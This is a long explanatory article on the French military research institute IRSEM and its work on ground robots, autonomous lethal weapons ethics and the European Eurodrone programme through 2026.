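# IRSEM's research on military AI, drones and new defence technologies

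## IRSEM, its armament researchers and what they publish

The Institut de recherche stratégique de l'École militaire (IRSEM, or Institute for Strategic Research) is the research institute of the French Ministry of Armed Forces. It is named after the École militaire, the military complex in Paris where it has its offices. About half of its researchers work on particular countries or regions, such as China, Russia, the Gulf or the Sahel. A few people there have also written about military robots, artificial intelligence and drones (uncrewed air, land or sea vehicles steered remotely or by onboard software), but they publish little on these subjects, and irregularly. The main works are a 2012 study of ground robots, a 2018 note on European drones, and CIGAIA, a project on AI and information warfare that ended in 2026.

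### A research institute inside a ministry

The ministry set up IRSEM in 2009 by merging three of its research centres, which had covered the social sciences, defence history and higher military education. The ministerial order of 15 October 2010, *Arrêté portant organisation de l'institut de recherche stratégique de l'École militaire* (*Bulletin officiel des armées*, 2010), gave the institute its legal basis and placed it under the deputy chief of staff for human resources in the armed forces staff. On 22 December 2015 the minister signed a second order with the same title (*Bulletin officiel des armées*, 2016), which moved IRSEM to the ministry's directorate for international relations and strategy (DGRIS), where it remains.

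IRSEM says it has about forty permanent researchers, civilian and military, plus about ten doctoral and postdoctoral residents, interns and students. The forty probably include managers and support staff. In the 2022-23 session, the head of DGRIS told a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the institute had 38 full-time posts and the directorate itself had 227. IRSEM's current team page lists 28 researchers, including postdocs. The ministry fully funds the institute, but its teams can also compete for research grants, and in 2020 one of them won money from the national research agency (ANR) for the first time.

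IRSEM's publications carry a notice that they bind only their authors and are "in no way" an official position of the ministry, as worded in a research note reproduced in the March 2026 issue of IRSEM's *La Lettre* (2026). An author can therefore criticise French policy without committing the minister, and a reader cannot take a study that recommends buying a certain drone as a sign that France will buy it.

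The institute's independence in other respects depends on who makes the appointments. Under the 2015 order, the minister appoints the director, the secretary general and the scientific director, on a proposal from the DGRIS official to whom the institute answers. A scientific council advises on the research programme and on the quality of the work that the institute's management sends to it. Six ministry officials sit on the council by right, including the chief of the defence staff, the minister's chief of staff and the head of the agency that buys France's weapons. These six jointly define the institute's research areas, a power absent from the 2010 order. The minister also appoints the council's outside scholars, whose number fell from fourteen to eight between 2010 and 2015.

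Other rules make IRSEM more like a university. Permanent civilian researchers need a doctorate, and the scientific director must be a university professor or hold an equivalent rank in research. IRSEM says its publications go through double-blind review, in which author and reviewer do not know each other's names. The institute's director is responsible for its scientific output, and neither order gives the minister a right to approve a text before publication. These rules protect researchers' conclusions reasonably well but protect their choice of subjects much less, which matters for work on armaments because the ministry is the main customer of the industry under study. IRSEM also does research for internal use to meet needs the ministry expresses, and outsiders cannot tell how it differs from the published research. The institute acknowledges that it sometimes faces contradictory academic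 and defence expectations.

### Formats

The length of an IRSEM text is a fair guide to how much evidence it can hold.

| Format | Usual length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Study (*étude*) | Roughly 55 to 115 pages | Full research on one subject, or the papers of a conference |
| Research note (*note de recherche*) | About 20 pages | One argument, with cases to test it |
| Strategic brief (*brève stratégique*) | 2 pages | A quick reading of a current question |
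| Strategic watch (*veille stratégique*) | 4 or 5 pages, every two months | A running record of one subject, so far China's military and dual-use sites abroad |
| Newsletter (*La Lettre*) | Monthly | Staff news, new publications, accounts of seminars |

IRSEM (2026) announced the first issue of its new strategic watch in its January newsletter. In its English catalogue, *Publications*, IRSEM usually calls a study a "report" and a research note a "research paper". The catalogue lists a reading time of about seven minutes for a brief and well over an hour for most full reports. A brief is too short to set out a method, a body of sources and a reply to objections, so it is better read as an informed opinion than as a finding. IRSEM also has an academic journal, *Les Champs de Mars*, published by a university press.

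### The armament and defence economics domain

IRSEM divides its researchers into six domains. It describes the armament and defence economics domain as covering the economics of defence and the strategic questions raised by new technology, access to natural resources and the environment. The domain uses qualitative and quantitative methods and draws on defence economics, the history of technology and geography. Much of its work concerns the defence industrial base (*base industrielle et technologique de défense*, or BITD), which consists of the companies, skills and research bodies that design and make a country's military equipment.

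An earlier version of the domain's page on IRSEM's website listed only three people. Océane Zubeldia, a historian of technology, directs the domain. Yves Auffret, a captain, works on cyberspace and coordinated CIGAIA. Marine de Guglielmo Weber covers the environment, energy and strategic raw materials. Two more have joined since. Eugénie Stoclet, a postdoctoral fellow, works on the geopolitics of water and adaptation to climate change. IRSEM (2025) announced her arrival in its October newsletter. Samuel B. H. Faure, a political scientist, arrived in January 2026.

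Faure's work is the closest in the domain to the politics of arms production. His profile page, IRSEM's *Dr. Samuel B. H. Faure*, lists his subjects as military-industrial policy, the government of the European Union and Europe's rearmament since the invasion of Ukraine. It does not mention AI. His 2020 book *Avec ou sans l'Europe* ("With or without Europe") is about the dilemma of French armament policy. The book and the 2024 and 2025 articles on his page predate his arrival, so they show his expertise but are not IRSEM research.

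The domain's membership has not changed since Faure joined. The May issue of IRSEM's *La Lettre* (2026) welcomed Amélie Férey, a specialist in Israeli defence policy, as director of data projects and institutional relations. Hers is the only appointment since Faure's whose title suggests technology, but she belongs to the institute's management, not the armament team.

On IRSEM's team page, the words "artificial intelligence" and "robotics" appear only under Strategies, Norms and Doctrines, a separate domain from that of the armament researchers. The page presents them as technologies that raise questions of international law. The domain has four researchers, whose listed specialities are international security, space, military operations and new forms of warfare, and the domain's general field of strategies and norms. Nobody at IRSEM has AI or drones in their current job title.

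### Zubeldia and the history of drones

Zubeldia used to be IRSEM's researcher on "drones, industries and innovation", according to a staff chart of December 2018 (IRSEM, 2018). According to her undated IRSEM CV on the ministry's archive site, she wrote a student dissertation in Aix-en-Provence in 2002-03 on the use of drones as a future system of forces, then served as an air force officer from 2003 to 2014. While serving, she completed a doctorate in the history of technology and innovation at the University of Paris IV-Sorbonne in 2009, with a thesis on the origins of drone systems. The CV lists her current subjects as industrial strategies, innovation, new energies and "green defence". She is a historian of drones and an analyst of the industry that makes them, and the CV does not present her as a specialist in AI.

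Her book *Histoire des drones* ("History of Drones") came out in 2012, outside the institute's own publication series. It corrects the common view of drones as an invention of the 2000s by tracing powered uncrewed aircraft back to 1917. That year, British engineers launched the Aerial Target, a small radio-controlled monoplane, while in the United States Elmer Sperry and Peter Hewitt were working on an aeroplane that gyroscopes would hold on a set course. Remote control and onboard guidance are therefore both about as old as military aviation.

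In 1917, engineers had an aircraft that could keep flying without a pilot but could not recognise anything below it. The changes since then are easier to see in terms of autonomy, the degree to which a system carries out a task, such as navigating or selecting a target, without human input. Autonomy has to be judged task by task, because the same machine can have more of it in one task than in another. A modern drone may be highly autonomous in navigation, holding its altitude and flying home alone, while a person on the ground makes every decision about what it watches or strikes. Many medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones work this way. These are large uncrewed aircraft, such as the American Reaper, that armed forces use mainly for surveillance and targeting. They typically fly at several thousand metres and can stay up for a day or so.

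The newer development is in the other tasks. The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, notes in a recent report summary that drones now operate at sea and increasingly on land as well as in the air, and that since 2021 the growing use of AI has shortened the time between detection and decision and made systems more autonomous. This makes it harder to maintain human control, meaning that people set the limits of a weapon's use, can intervene, and answer for the result. A radio-controlled aeroplane of 1917 met that requirement almost automatically because it was of little use without its operator, whereas a weapon whose software selects targets meets it only if people design and command it that way. The long history of the drone therefore offers little guidance on human control, and arguments about it have to rest on law, doctrine and evidence of how the systems behave.

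### How much of the output concerns drones, robots or AI

IRSEM publishes very little on drones, robots or AI. In its January, March and June 2026 newsletters, the institute announced ten publications of its own, none of them on these subjects. Three are issues of its watch on China's presence abroad. The January newsletter also lists studies of the Tunisian army and police and of deterrence around Taiwan, with briefs on Yemen and on the American raid in Venezuela. In March IRSEM added a study of how countries write constitutions during armed conflict and a note on Donald Trump's way of negotiating. The June newsletter (IRSEM, 2026) lists a study of armed forces in disaster relief. The January 2025 newsletter (IRSEM, 2025) also had nothing on drones, robots or AI. It announced two briefs, on Taiwan's foreign policy and on Europe's relations with Trump, and a journal issue on nuclear weapons.

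Four newsletter issues are a sample and could miss a month with a drone study, but the studies are numbered consecutively, which makes it possible to check for missing ones. IRSEM published studies 130 to 136 between January and June 2026. The January, March and June newsletters leave out three of them. Two of these, on Chinese strategies in Oceania and on sustainable defence in the Nordic countries, are in the April newsletter (IRSEM, 2026). The third is a text by the British historian Hew Strachan on how wars end. None of the seven studies, which are IRSEM's longest publications of that half-year, deals with drones, robots or AI. De Guglielmo Weber, from the armament domain, contributed to two of them, on sustainable defence and on disaster relief.

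Over a longer period the count rises slightly. The first page of the English catalogue, IRSEM's *Publications*, lists 42 titles, all but one of them from 2022 to 2026. Only one, a July 2023 brief on information warfare, is about AI, and none is about drones or robots. The English list is only a selection from a larger French output, so it shows proportions at best. Still, one would have expected more titles on these subjects, since those years include the whole of the full-scale war in Ukraine, in which both sides have used drones on an unprecedented scale.

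These figures count only each text's main subject, and the technology also appears in texts about other subjects. The second China watch reports that in January 2026 a Chinese drone flew within 12 nautical miles of the Taiwanese-held Pratas Islands for the first time, in airspace where Taipei had said it would respond. At an IRSEM seminar that March, Ariane Thévenet of the University of Lille described how the aircraft plant at Shenyang was working with the AI company DeepSeek on stealth fighters, and mentioned "Red Eyes", a virtual pilot for combat drones. IRSEM's regional specialists may well follow military AI more closely than its titles suggest, as one feature of the armed forces they study.

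A count of publications also leaves out research under way. IRSEM and its partners worked on CIGAIA for three and a half years, and when IRSEM announced the end of the project on 30 June 2026, it said publications were still to follow.

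## Ground robots and human control of weapons

IRSEM's main work on ground robots is *Robotique et guerres futures* ("Robotics and future wars"), a 42-page study written when armies had about ten years' experience of such machines. In it, Antonin Tisseron (2012) asked whether robots were opening a new age of war. He was an associate researcher at the research centre of Saint-Cyr, the French army's officer school, not a member of IRSEM's staff, and he drew on the centre's work.

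Tisseron described two views of robots in war. One compares their arrival to that of gunpowder, while the other holds that the rules of war do not change and that the value of the new tools is uncertain. Land armies mostly took the sceptical view, for reasons of organisation and budget. Tisseron shared many of their doubts but still expected robots to be used more and more in future wars.

### What robots had done by 2012

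When the US Army's V Corps entered Iraq in 2003, it had one drone and no ground robots. Five years later there were 12,000 ground robots in the country, mostly PackBots and Talons, small tracked machines that soldiers used for scouting and for destroying bombs. Israel was the other leader in ground robots. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, its researchers built a two-metre robot snake to crawl into Hezbollah's tunnels, and its army watched the borders with a remote-controlled vehicle called the Guardium.

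The main attraction of robots was saving lives. An American general, Rick Lynch, told arms manufacturers in 2009 that robots could have saved 122 of the 155 soldiers his unit had lost in Iraq. Robots also do not tire or panic, and they allow a shrinking army to watch more ground. Tisseron compared the cost of an American soldier in Afghanistan, about $1 million a year, with the $150,000 price of a PackBot. This comparison is too favourable to the robot, because it sets a purchase price against a year's full costs and leaves out the cost of the operator, who is also a soldier in Afghanistan.

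Some of the objections came from the same wars, in which American soldiers had risked their lives to recover robots, partly because commanders had told them to take great care of the machines and partly because they had grown attached to them. Coste and Taravella (2012) examined soldiers' relations with robots in a separate study, *Relation homme-robot*. IRSEM steered the work, and the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique, a Paris think tank, carried it out. IRSEM's slide presentation of the project, *EPS ROBO* (2013), describes it as an exploratory study of the psychological and social effects of having more robots in military units, excluding the legal framework.

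Enemies also adapted. Afghan insurgents hid bombs in bins and camouflaged holes to keep robots away. In 2009, Iraqi insurgents used $26 software to intercept video from an American Predator drone. France was guiding its own Harfang drones in Afghanistan through a rented civilian satellite that it shared with news media.

The US Army had meanwhile become cautious. Congress had set a goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015, but by January 2011 the army had cut the robots in its main modernisation programme down to small unarmed machines for searching buildings, caves and tunnels. It had dropped several projects, including the MULE, a robotic supply vehicle, because the Pentagon thought the vehicle met neither immediate needs nor expected threats.

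### An ambush replayed with robots

On 18 August 2008, Taliban fighters ambushed a French platoon in Afghanistan's Uzbeen valley. Ten French soldiers died in the battle. Michel Goya, a French colonel, wrote about what robots might have changed there, and Tisseron later discussed the same case.

The platoon had to climb to a mountain pass and needed to know what was on the far slope. A robot could have scouted ahead. Tisseron thought a drone would often do this better than a ground robot, since it sees more from above and adds nothing to the platoon's load if someone elsewhere flies it. But a ground robot can move under cover, examine a suspicious object up close and enter a room or cave. Once the shooting started, ground robots might have brought up ammunition, strengthened the platoon's defence or given covering fire from a distance.

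However, the soldiers under fire had neither the time nor the people to steer a robot. Tisseron concluded that a useful robot would have to move and detect possible targets by itself. The platoon leader would give it a mission and turn to other things. If the robot sent an alert, the leader could take back control, identify the target and decide whether to authorise fire. Tisseron compared such a robot to a soldier or a three-man team that carries out an order and reports back.

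This keeps a person in charge of each shot, but it requires that person's attention at the worst moment of the fight and depends on a radio link that may fail. The less time the leader has, the stronger the case for letting the machine fire on its own. Tisseron reported that the US Navy already saw human authorisation as a limit on the performance of Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft.

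He believed the Ottawa Convention required signatories, at least, to keep a robot's weapons under human control. That reading is too broad, because the convention bans anti-personnel mines, while the general duty to tell combatants from civilians comes from the Geneva Conventions' additional protocols and from customary law. The Uzbeen case is also a thought experiment, and no trial showed that any robot of the time could have crossed the terrain.

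### Tisseron's conclusion

On the cover, IRSEM wrote that the study showed the answer lay in fitting tools to missions and in the intelligence of military users. Tisseron's own, more practical conclusion was that neither soldiers nor scientists had a clear idea of what robots were for, so armies should prefer versatile equipment, continue research on uncertain technologies and put off large-scale production. He also recommended that regiments and training schools experiment alongside the general staffs.

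Tisseron had some evidence that users mattered. A professor at the US Naval Academy told a Saint-Cyr student officer that he could design a robot for a precise mission, but that the naval officer across the desk did not know what mission to give him. Tisseron also recalled the campaign of 1940, when France had more and better tanks than Germany but the Germans used theirs better, by grouping them in armoured divisions. These examples show that good equipment can fail without good doctrine, but not that the equipment matters less, and Tisseron did not quite claim that it does. He expected economic and technological capacity to be crucial in this century's wars, along with the number of robots and the ability to integrate them with other units.

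### Jeangène Vilmer's case against a ban

Tisseron mentioned the ethics of armed robots only briefly. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, who directed IRSEM from 2016 to 2022, wrote about the subject at length, but he made his main argument before he joined. In *Robots létaux autonomes*, Jeangène Vilmer (2012), then at McGill University in Montreal, called autonomous lethal robots a harder problem than drones and noted that the French army was considering using autonomous robots by 2035. He set out his full position two years later, while teaching at Sciences Po in Paris.

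In *Terminator Ethics*, Jeangène Vilmer (2014) defined an autonomous lethal weapon as one that, once activated, can decide on the target and the strike without human intervention or supervision, while adapting to a changing environment. He included "once activated" because people always design, program and deploy the weapon first. He disliked the phrase "fully autonomous" for the same reason, since he thought it would fit only machines designed by other machines. Adapting to a changing environment is what distinguishes an autonomous weapon from an automatic one. He classed Phalanx as automatic because it gives the same response to the same signal.

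Jeangène Vilmer opposed a preventive ban, meaning a treaty against such weapons before anyone has them. He argued that landmines were plainly unlawful by the time states banned them, because they had killed and maimed civilians for decades, while autonomous weapons had no record yet. Supporters of a ban appealed to the precautionary principle. He replied that the principle could also count against a ban, because it would be wrong to forgo a machine that harmed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. He proposed judging a weapon by whether it respects the law of war at least as well as a human would in similar circumstances, a standard known as the Arkin test after the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. He thought commanders might even have a duty to use a machine that passed, to spare their own soldiers unnecessary risk.

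He also doubted that a treaty would work, because it would bind only the states that signed it and not armed groups, would be hard to verify, and might hold back civilian uses of the same technology. He wanted limits on use instead. Commanders would send autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or anti-aircraft batteries, and only in places with few civilians, such as the open sea. In uncertain cases, the weapon would stop and request instructions from its commanders, and a person could switch off its ability to fire.

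These limits leave few uses for the machines Tisseron studied. Jeangène Vilmer thought autonomous weapons had very little use in towns, but armies want ground robots largely for towns, tunnels and villages. He gave two examples of restraint. Britain modified its Brimstone missile for Afghanistan so that a person would choose the target, and the Americans withdrew SWORDS, a small robot with a machine gun, from Iraq because it behaved dangerously. However, SWORDS was remote-controlled, and Tisseron gives a different account of its troubles, in which insurgents reportedly tipped some over and took the guns. In both wars, Western armies were trying to win over the population, which gave them a reason for restraint that a country fighting for survival may not have.

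Jeangène Vilmer returned to the subject in October 2021, while he was at IRSEM, at a conference the institute held with CESA, the French air force's centre for strategic studies. His resulting chapter, *Ethique et diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2022), is the closest later link between IRSEM and this debate, although it came out in a CESA series. By then states had discussed the weapons in Geneva for eight years, and he had sat with the French delegation for the first three. He called a ban illusory because the great powers opposed it, and proposed a non-binding code of conduct based on his earlier limits. He added a rule that the autonomous mode should be used only when a human cannot make the decision, either because there is too little time or because communications have failed. He also conceded that a weapon a person can switch off is supervised rather than fully autonomous.

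### The reply from supporters of a treaty

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, is a general reply to opponents of a ban and covers most of Jeangène Vilmer's points. On limits of use, it cites cluster munitions. Their defenders had said armies could lawfully drop them on a lone military target in a desert, but armies later used them in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Human Rights Watch expected the same of autonomous weapons once states had them in stock.

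Jeangène Vilmer argued that a weapon unable to respect the law would never enter service, because Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons. Human Rights Watch answered that fewer than 30 states were known to have a review process, and that no state was known to have stopped a weapon because it failed a review. It also argued that states find it hard to give up a technology after investing heavily in it, so it would be too late to act once there was proof of harm. It added that a ban could also cover development and production, and that the stigma could influence states that did not sign.

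Human Rights Watch has the better evidence on how armies behave, because the cluster munitions are a real case and Jeangène Vilmer's limits depend on restraint during a war. He has the stronger point on politics, because a stigma may well influence some states outside a treaty but is a weak tool against the major powers if they all stay out. The campaign has continued regardless. In January 2024, Fortin, Jeannerod and colleagues (2024) argued in *France Should Commit to an International Treaty on Autonomous Weapons* that France, having started the Geneva talks, could do much more.

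### France's two classes of weapon

France rejects some autonomous weapons and accepts others. This is state policy, not an IRSEM finding. The government had already renounced fully autonomous weapons when the minister asked the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises her, for an opinion in January 2020. The committee delivered its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* in April 2021. IRSEM's director, Jeangène Vilmer, was a member of the committee, which is the opinion's only connection with the institute.

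The committee used the French abbreviation SALA for a fully autonomous lethal weapon but gave it a narrower meaning than Jeangène Vilmer had in 2014. It defined a SALA as a weapon that can change its own operating rules, especially those for engaging targets, and go beyond the framework people set for it. A partially autonomous lethal weapon, or SALIA, stays inside that framework. After assessing the situation, commanders may assign it tasks such as identifying and engaging targets, within limits of time and place.

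| Class | What the software can do | Examples | Committee's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated weapon | Respond to a set signal in a set way | Naval mine, proximity fuse | No objection |
| Partially autonomous lethal weapon | Find and engage targets inside limits set by commanders | Harop and Kargu-2, according to Jeangène Vilmer | Acceptable under conditions |
| Fully autonomous lethal weapon | Change its own rules and leave those limits | None existed in 2021 | Refuse use, manufacture and export |

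The Defence Ethics Committee rejected fully autonomous weapons because they would break the chain of command and conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must be free to dispose of its armed forces. It also argued that nobody could guarantee such weapons would respect the law of war, and that using them would go against the honour and dignity of French soldiers. The ministry said it would study the opinion. According to ActuIA, a French news site on AI, the ministry also condemned any wish to develop, use or export weapons that can change their rules for using lethal force beyond the initial framework, which is the committee's own test.

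The line is hardest to draw for a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles until it finds a target. A commander might tell one to search an area for two hours and destroy any radar of a certain type, with nobody watching it after launch. This may well be an autonomous lethal weapon under Jeangène Vilmer's 2014 definition, because it selects and strikes targets without intervention or supervision. It can be partially autonomous under the committee's definition, because the software cannot change the area, the time or the type of target. Whether France rejects such a weapon therefore depends on which definition it uses, and a parliamentary report of July 2020 had used one close to Jeangène Vilmer's.

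The committee also noted that some experts see a contradiction in the idea of a machine rewriting its own program, since a person must first have programmed it to do so. It admitted that in exceptional cases a commander might gain an advantage from letting a weapon override its specifications. A system that keeps learning during a mission might also behave in ways nobody intended. The committee therefore wanted the distinction to rest on technical safeguards and certification as well as on proper use. Even existing weapons are hard to classify. The committee discussed Phalanx, which can select and destroy targets without human intervention, under the risks of partially autonomous weapons, although Jeangène Vilmer had classed it as automatic.

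In 2014 Jeangène Vilmer himself described how states could make the problem disappear by defining these weapons so narrowly that nobody would ever build one. In *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, written in a personal capacity while he directed IRSEM, Jeangène Vilmer (2021) called this a legitimate concern about the French definition too. He answered that the committee had meant to move the discussion to the weapons that matter, and that classing a weapon as partially autonomous does not make it acceptable. His answer is partly fair, since the committee attached many conditions. But Human Rights Watch wants a person to control each individual attack, and the French conditions let commanders delegate an attack in advance. Both sides reject machines that write their own rules, so they disagree mainly about the partially autonomous class.

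The French classes also leave out software that suggests targets to people, which has been central to the argument about AI in Gaza. The Defence Ethics Committee set decision-support software aside in 2021 and took up the wider use of AI by French forces in its *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025). Before she joined IRSEM's management in 2026, Amélie Férey wrote about military AI in Ukraine and Gaza for Ifri, the French Institute of International Relations.

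### The 2012 study after Ukraine

On 13 April 2026 the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, announced that ground robots and drones had taken a Russian position without infantry for the first time in the war. He said the Russian soldiers had surrendered and Ukraine had lost nobody. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* reports that he did not say which operation he meant, and points to one by the Khartiya brigade of the National Guard. The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) cites experts who described the statement, which he made while addressing the arms industry, as mainly a public relations move. The assault may well have happened as he described, but it is a single case and few details are public.

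The figures for routine work matter more. Ukrainian ground robots carried out over 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, or roughly 240 a day, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). EGE's *Robotisation du champ de bataille* puts the robots' share of logistics around the towns of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad at over 90%, but it is a student report from a French business school and weak support for so high a number. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research organisation, called the capture a milestone but predicted that robots would have their greatest effect in supporting roles for the foreseeable future, because there are serious obstacles to replacing infantry with them.

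This fits Tisseron's view that robots would first help soldiers with particular tasks. He ended with a 1939 remark by Camille Rougeron, a French writer on air power, that a new weapon begins in a modest supporting role, then takes a direct part in the fighting and finally creates new missions of its own. In Ukraine, ground robots are still mostly in supporting roles, though some are now used in combat. The war there also shows how much a robot's usefulness depends on the kind of war being fought. The US Army dropped the MULE because it did not suit Iraq and Afghanistan, but fifteen years later carrying supplies had become a major job for robots on the Ukrainian front, where drones watch the roads.

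Tisseron's claim that robots need a good deal of autonomy to be worth having looks weaker, because Ukrainian soldiers have steered many of their ground robots remotely and still found them useful. Autonomy would still let one operator run several robots, and it could help them keep working when jamming cuts the operator's link.

Zelensky claimed that no infantry took part in the April assault. That leaves open who or what chose the targets, so the assault does not show that machines can do without human control. The surrender is a reason for caution, because soldiers who give themselves up are no longer lawful targets, and Human Rights Watch and Jeangène Vilmer both listed recognising such people as a hard problem for machines. An operator watching through a camera can make that judgement if the picture is good enough and the link holds.

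## The European surveillance drone and industrial sovereignty

Since 2004, European companies and governments have repeatedly tried to build their own MALE drone, mainly to avoid depending on American and Israeli aircraft. IRSEM's main text on these attempts is a short research note from March 2018, *Un espace européen des drones* ("A European drone space"). In it, Lavallée and Zubeldia (2018) asked why the attempts had failed and what the European Union could do to help. Chantal Lavallée was a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Océane Zubeldia is IRSEM's historian of drones.

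The issue behind the note is industrial sovereignty, a state's ability to design, produce, maintain and use its weapons without another state's permission or supplies. Surveillance drones are a sensitive case because they collect intelligence. A country that flies an American drone needs American parts and software, and may need American consent to change how it uses it.

### Five failed projects

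In 2004 EADS, the aerospace group that later became Airbus, launched Euromale, the first European programme for a long-endurance drone. France, Spain, the Netherlands and Finland were partners. Sweden dropped out because of the cost, and Germany, which the partners had hoped to include, was already committed to a higher-flying drone within NATO. The project collapsed because France and Germany could not agree on how long the aircraft should stay up, how high it should fly and what it should carry.

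EADS relaunched the programme three years later as Advanced-UAV. Around the same time, Dassault Aviation, which makes France's Rafale fighter, and the electronics companies Thales and Indra proposed a competing drone based on the Israeli Heron TP. Neither project succeeded, nor did Talarion, which EADS began in 2010 for Germany, France and Spain.

Also in 2010, France and Britain signed the Lancaster House defence agreements, outside the EU. Dassault then joined the British company BAE Systems to develop a drone called Telemos. The two companies hoped it would enter service by about 2020, but it never did. EADS and Dassault had been on opposite sides throughout, and the French press called their rivalry a "drone war".

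Lavallée and Zubeldia put most of the blame on governments. A MALE drone affects a country's intelligence and the way it deploys troops abroad, and governments were reluctant to share decisions about either. Their armed forces also wanted different aircraft, and each country had its own defence industry to protect. American and Israeli drones were already on the market, and the modernised Harfang that EADS was offering France had to compete with the American Reaper.

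The note relies on official documents, press reports and earlier research, and it does not try to measure how much each cause mattered. "Weak political will" is the least useful explanation. A government that expects to pay more for an aircraft that arrives later and suits its forces less well has good reasons to hesitate. The availability of foreign drones probably explains more, because it made joint projects easy to leave. If a government can buy a Reaper, any quarrel over altitude or the division of work can be enough to end one.

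### Common rules for the sky

By 2018 a sixth attempt was under way. EU leaders had endorsed a European MALE drone in December 2013, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain had committed to one. In August 2016 they began a two-year study to define it, under OCCAR, which manages joint European arms programmes. Airbus, Dassault and Italy's Leonardo carried out the study, so the old rivals were now working on the same project. Lavallée and Zubeldia called the project promising but reported fears that political will would run out, or that some states would use European schemes to support their national programmes.

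They proposed connecting the military drone to the growing civil market. The European Commission has little power over defence, but it can regulate aviation and fund research. They argued that common rules would give manufacturers a single standard and a larger market, lowering prices and producing technology that armed forces could also use. At the time, almost half of the member states had no rules for civil drones. In 2015, European aviation officials and companies agreed in Riga that rules should be proportionate to risk and that a drone's owner or operator should always be identifiable. The opening of European airspace to civil drones, planned for 2016, had already been delayed until 2019 and would be gradual.

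Collision avoidance shows why civil and military interests overlap. A pilot on board can see other aircraft and turn away from them, but a drone has to detect them, work out whether their paths will cross, and change course in time. It also has to do this if the radio link fails, since the operator on the ground may then be unable to help. Until a drone can do so reliably, aviation authorities keep it in segregated airspace, which they reserve or restrict for it. This seriously limits an aircraft meant to fly long distances across Europe.

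Lavallée and Zubeldia described three projects of the European Defence Agency, the EU body for cooperation on military equipment:

- MIDCAS, from 2009, worked on detecting and avoiding other aircraft.
- DeSIRE, from 2012, was a joint project with the European Space Agency on using satellite links to fly drones outside segregated airspace.
- ERA, from December 2015, had 42 months and €31 million to develop more automation for drones in European airspace. Airbus led its group of sixteen companies.

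The note gives only one project budget, €31 million, and no test results from any of the three projects. Still, the case for cooperating on collision avoidance is strong. An aircraft that crosses borders needs rules that both sides accept, every country gains from fewer collisions, and no country has to reveal much about its intelligence. For the same reasons, collision avoidance is a poor guide to the rest of the programme, since countries can agree on how a drone should avoid an airliner and still disagree about its size, its price and who builds the engine.

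The note went further and argued that only regulation could give Europe access to a competitive market in military drones. That claim was too strong even in 2018. A better test, which the note quoted from a 2017 French Senate report, was whether Europe could meet a shared military need at a cost low enough to create a market.

### The Eurodrone in late 2026

The four-nation aircraft is now called the Eurodrone, and it has got further than its predecessors. The partners formally launched the programme in February 2022. According to The Defense Post's *Eurodrone Passes Critical Design Review, Moves Toward Prototype Phase*, the aircraft has passed the review of its detailed design, and the companies are moving on to prototypes.

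The partners ordered 20 systems, each with three aircraft and two ground stations. Janes reported that the original plan was for Germany to receive seven systems, Italy five, and France and Spain four each. The programme costs about €7 billion, or roughly €117 million per aircraft including development and ground stations. Airbus (2025) presented the drone as a "home-grown asset" that would strengthen Europe's strategic autonomy. The partners originally wanted it in service by 2025. In June 2026, *Dassault, Airbus in new Eurodrone row after fighter collapse, sources say* (Hepher, Siebold and Loeve) gave 2027 as the date of the first flight.

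France has since stopped planning to buy the Eurodrone. On 8 April 2026 the Assemblée nationale published a draft update of the military programming law, which sets defence spending for 2024 to 2030. *Airbus remains 'positive' on Eurodrone, despite likely French exit* (Jennings, 2026) quotes the draft's explanation that the European drone was proving "less suited for high-intensity warfare" and that cheaper French drones were emerging. The draft cut one system from the fleet planned for 2030 and six from the fleet planned for 2035. France's share of the joint order was four systems, so the six presumably included later purchases.

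However, France has not formally left. In June an Airbus executive still called France a full industrial partner and a future customer, according to Jennings (2026) in *ILA 2026*. The quarrel has been mainly between the companies. In European arms programmes, a country's share of the work usually depends on how much it buys, so the French decision threatened Dassault's work on the drone's flight controls and mission communications. Dassault asked Airbus for compensation. On 1 July its chief executive, Éric Trappier, told a Senate committee that "Airbus told us to get out", according to Reuters' *Dassault confirms fresh rift with Airbus over Eurodrone*.

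By November Dassault was out of the programme and had begun arbitration against Airbus, according to La Lettre's *Eurodrone : Airbus et Dassault vont régler leurs comptes devant un tribunal arbitral* (2026). (La Lettre is a news site unrelated to IRSEM's newsletter of the same name.) The article also reported that the French armed forces remain in the programme but will pay less.

Germany will pay about €800 million more for the Eurodrone, according to hartpunkt's *Deutschland muss rund 800 Millionen Euro für die Beschaffung der Eurodrohne nachschießen* (2026). The Greek aviation journalist Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *Eurodrone*, broke this down into €291.3 million for 2027 and €507.6 million in commitments for later years. The official reasons are improvements to the design and a change in how the partners share costs. He thought the change in cost sharing was probably linked to France's decision,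 but the figures do not show how much of the increase comes from it. An AI-generated summary published with his article puts the first flight in 2029. Another delay is plausible, but the summary is weak evidence for that date.

Lavallée and Zubeldia's diagnosis has held up well. Military needs diverged again, Airbus and Dassault fell out again, and one of the main partners found an alternative it preferred. This time the alternative was French. It was the Aarok, a lighter drone from Turgis & Gaillard in which the air force has shown interest.

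Their remedy looks weaker, because none of the reasons France or the companies have given for the split concerns airspace rules, and a larger civil market would not have settled any of them. The rules may well have been necessary for a European drone, but they could not keep the partners together. By the Senate's 2017 test, the Eurodrone no longer meets a need that France shares at a price France wants to pay.

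### What cheap drones have changed

The French government's argument about high-intensity war is based largely on the war in Ukraine. A MALE drone is useful where the enemy has few air defences, as in the Sahel, where France used its Reapers against jihadist groups. Trappier told the senators in July that in a war without full control of the air the Eurodrone would probably be "a fairly easy target". He was in a dispute with Airbus and had an interest in saying so, but the ministry had reached a similar view three months earlier.

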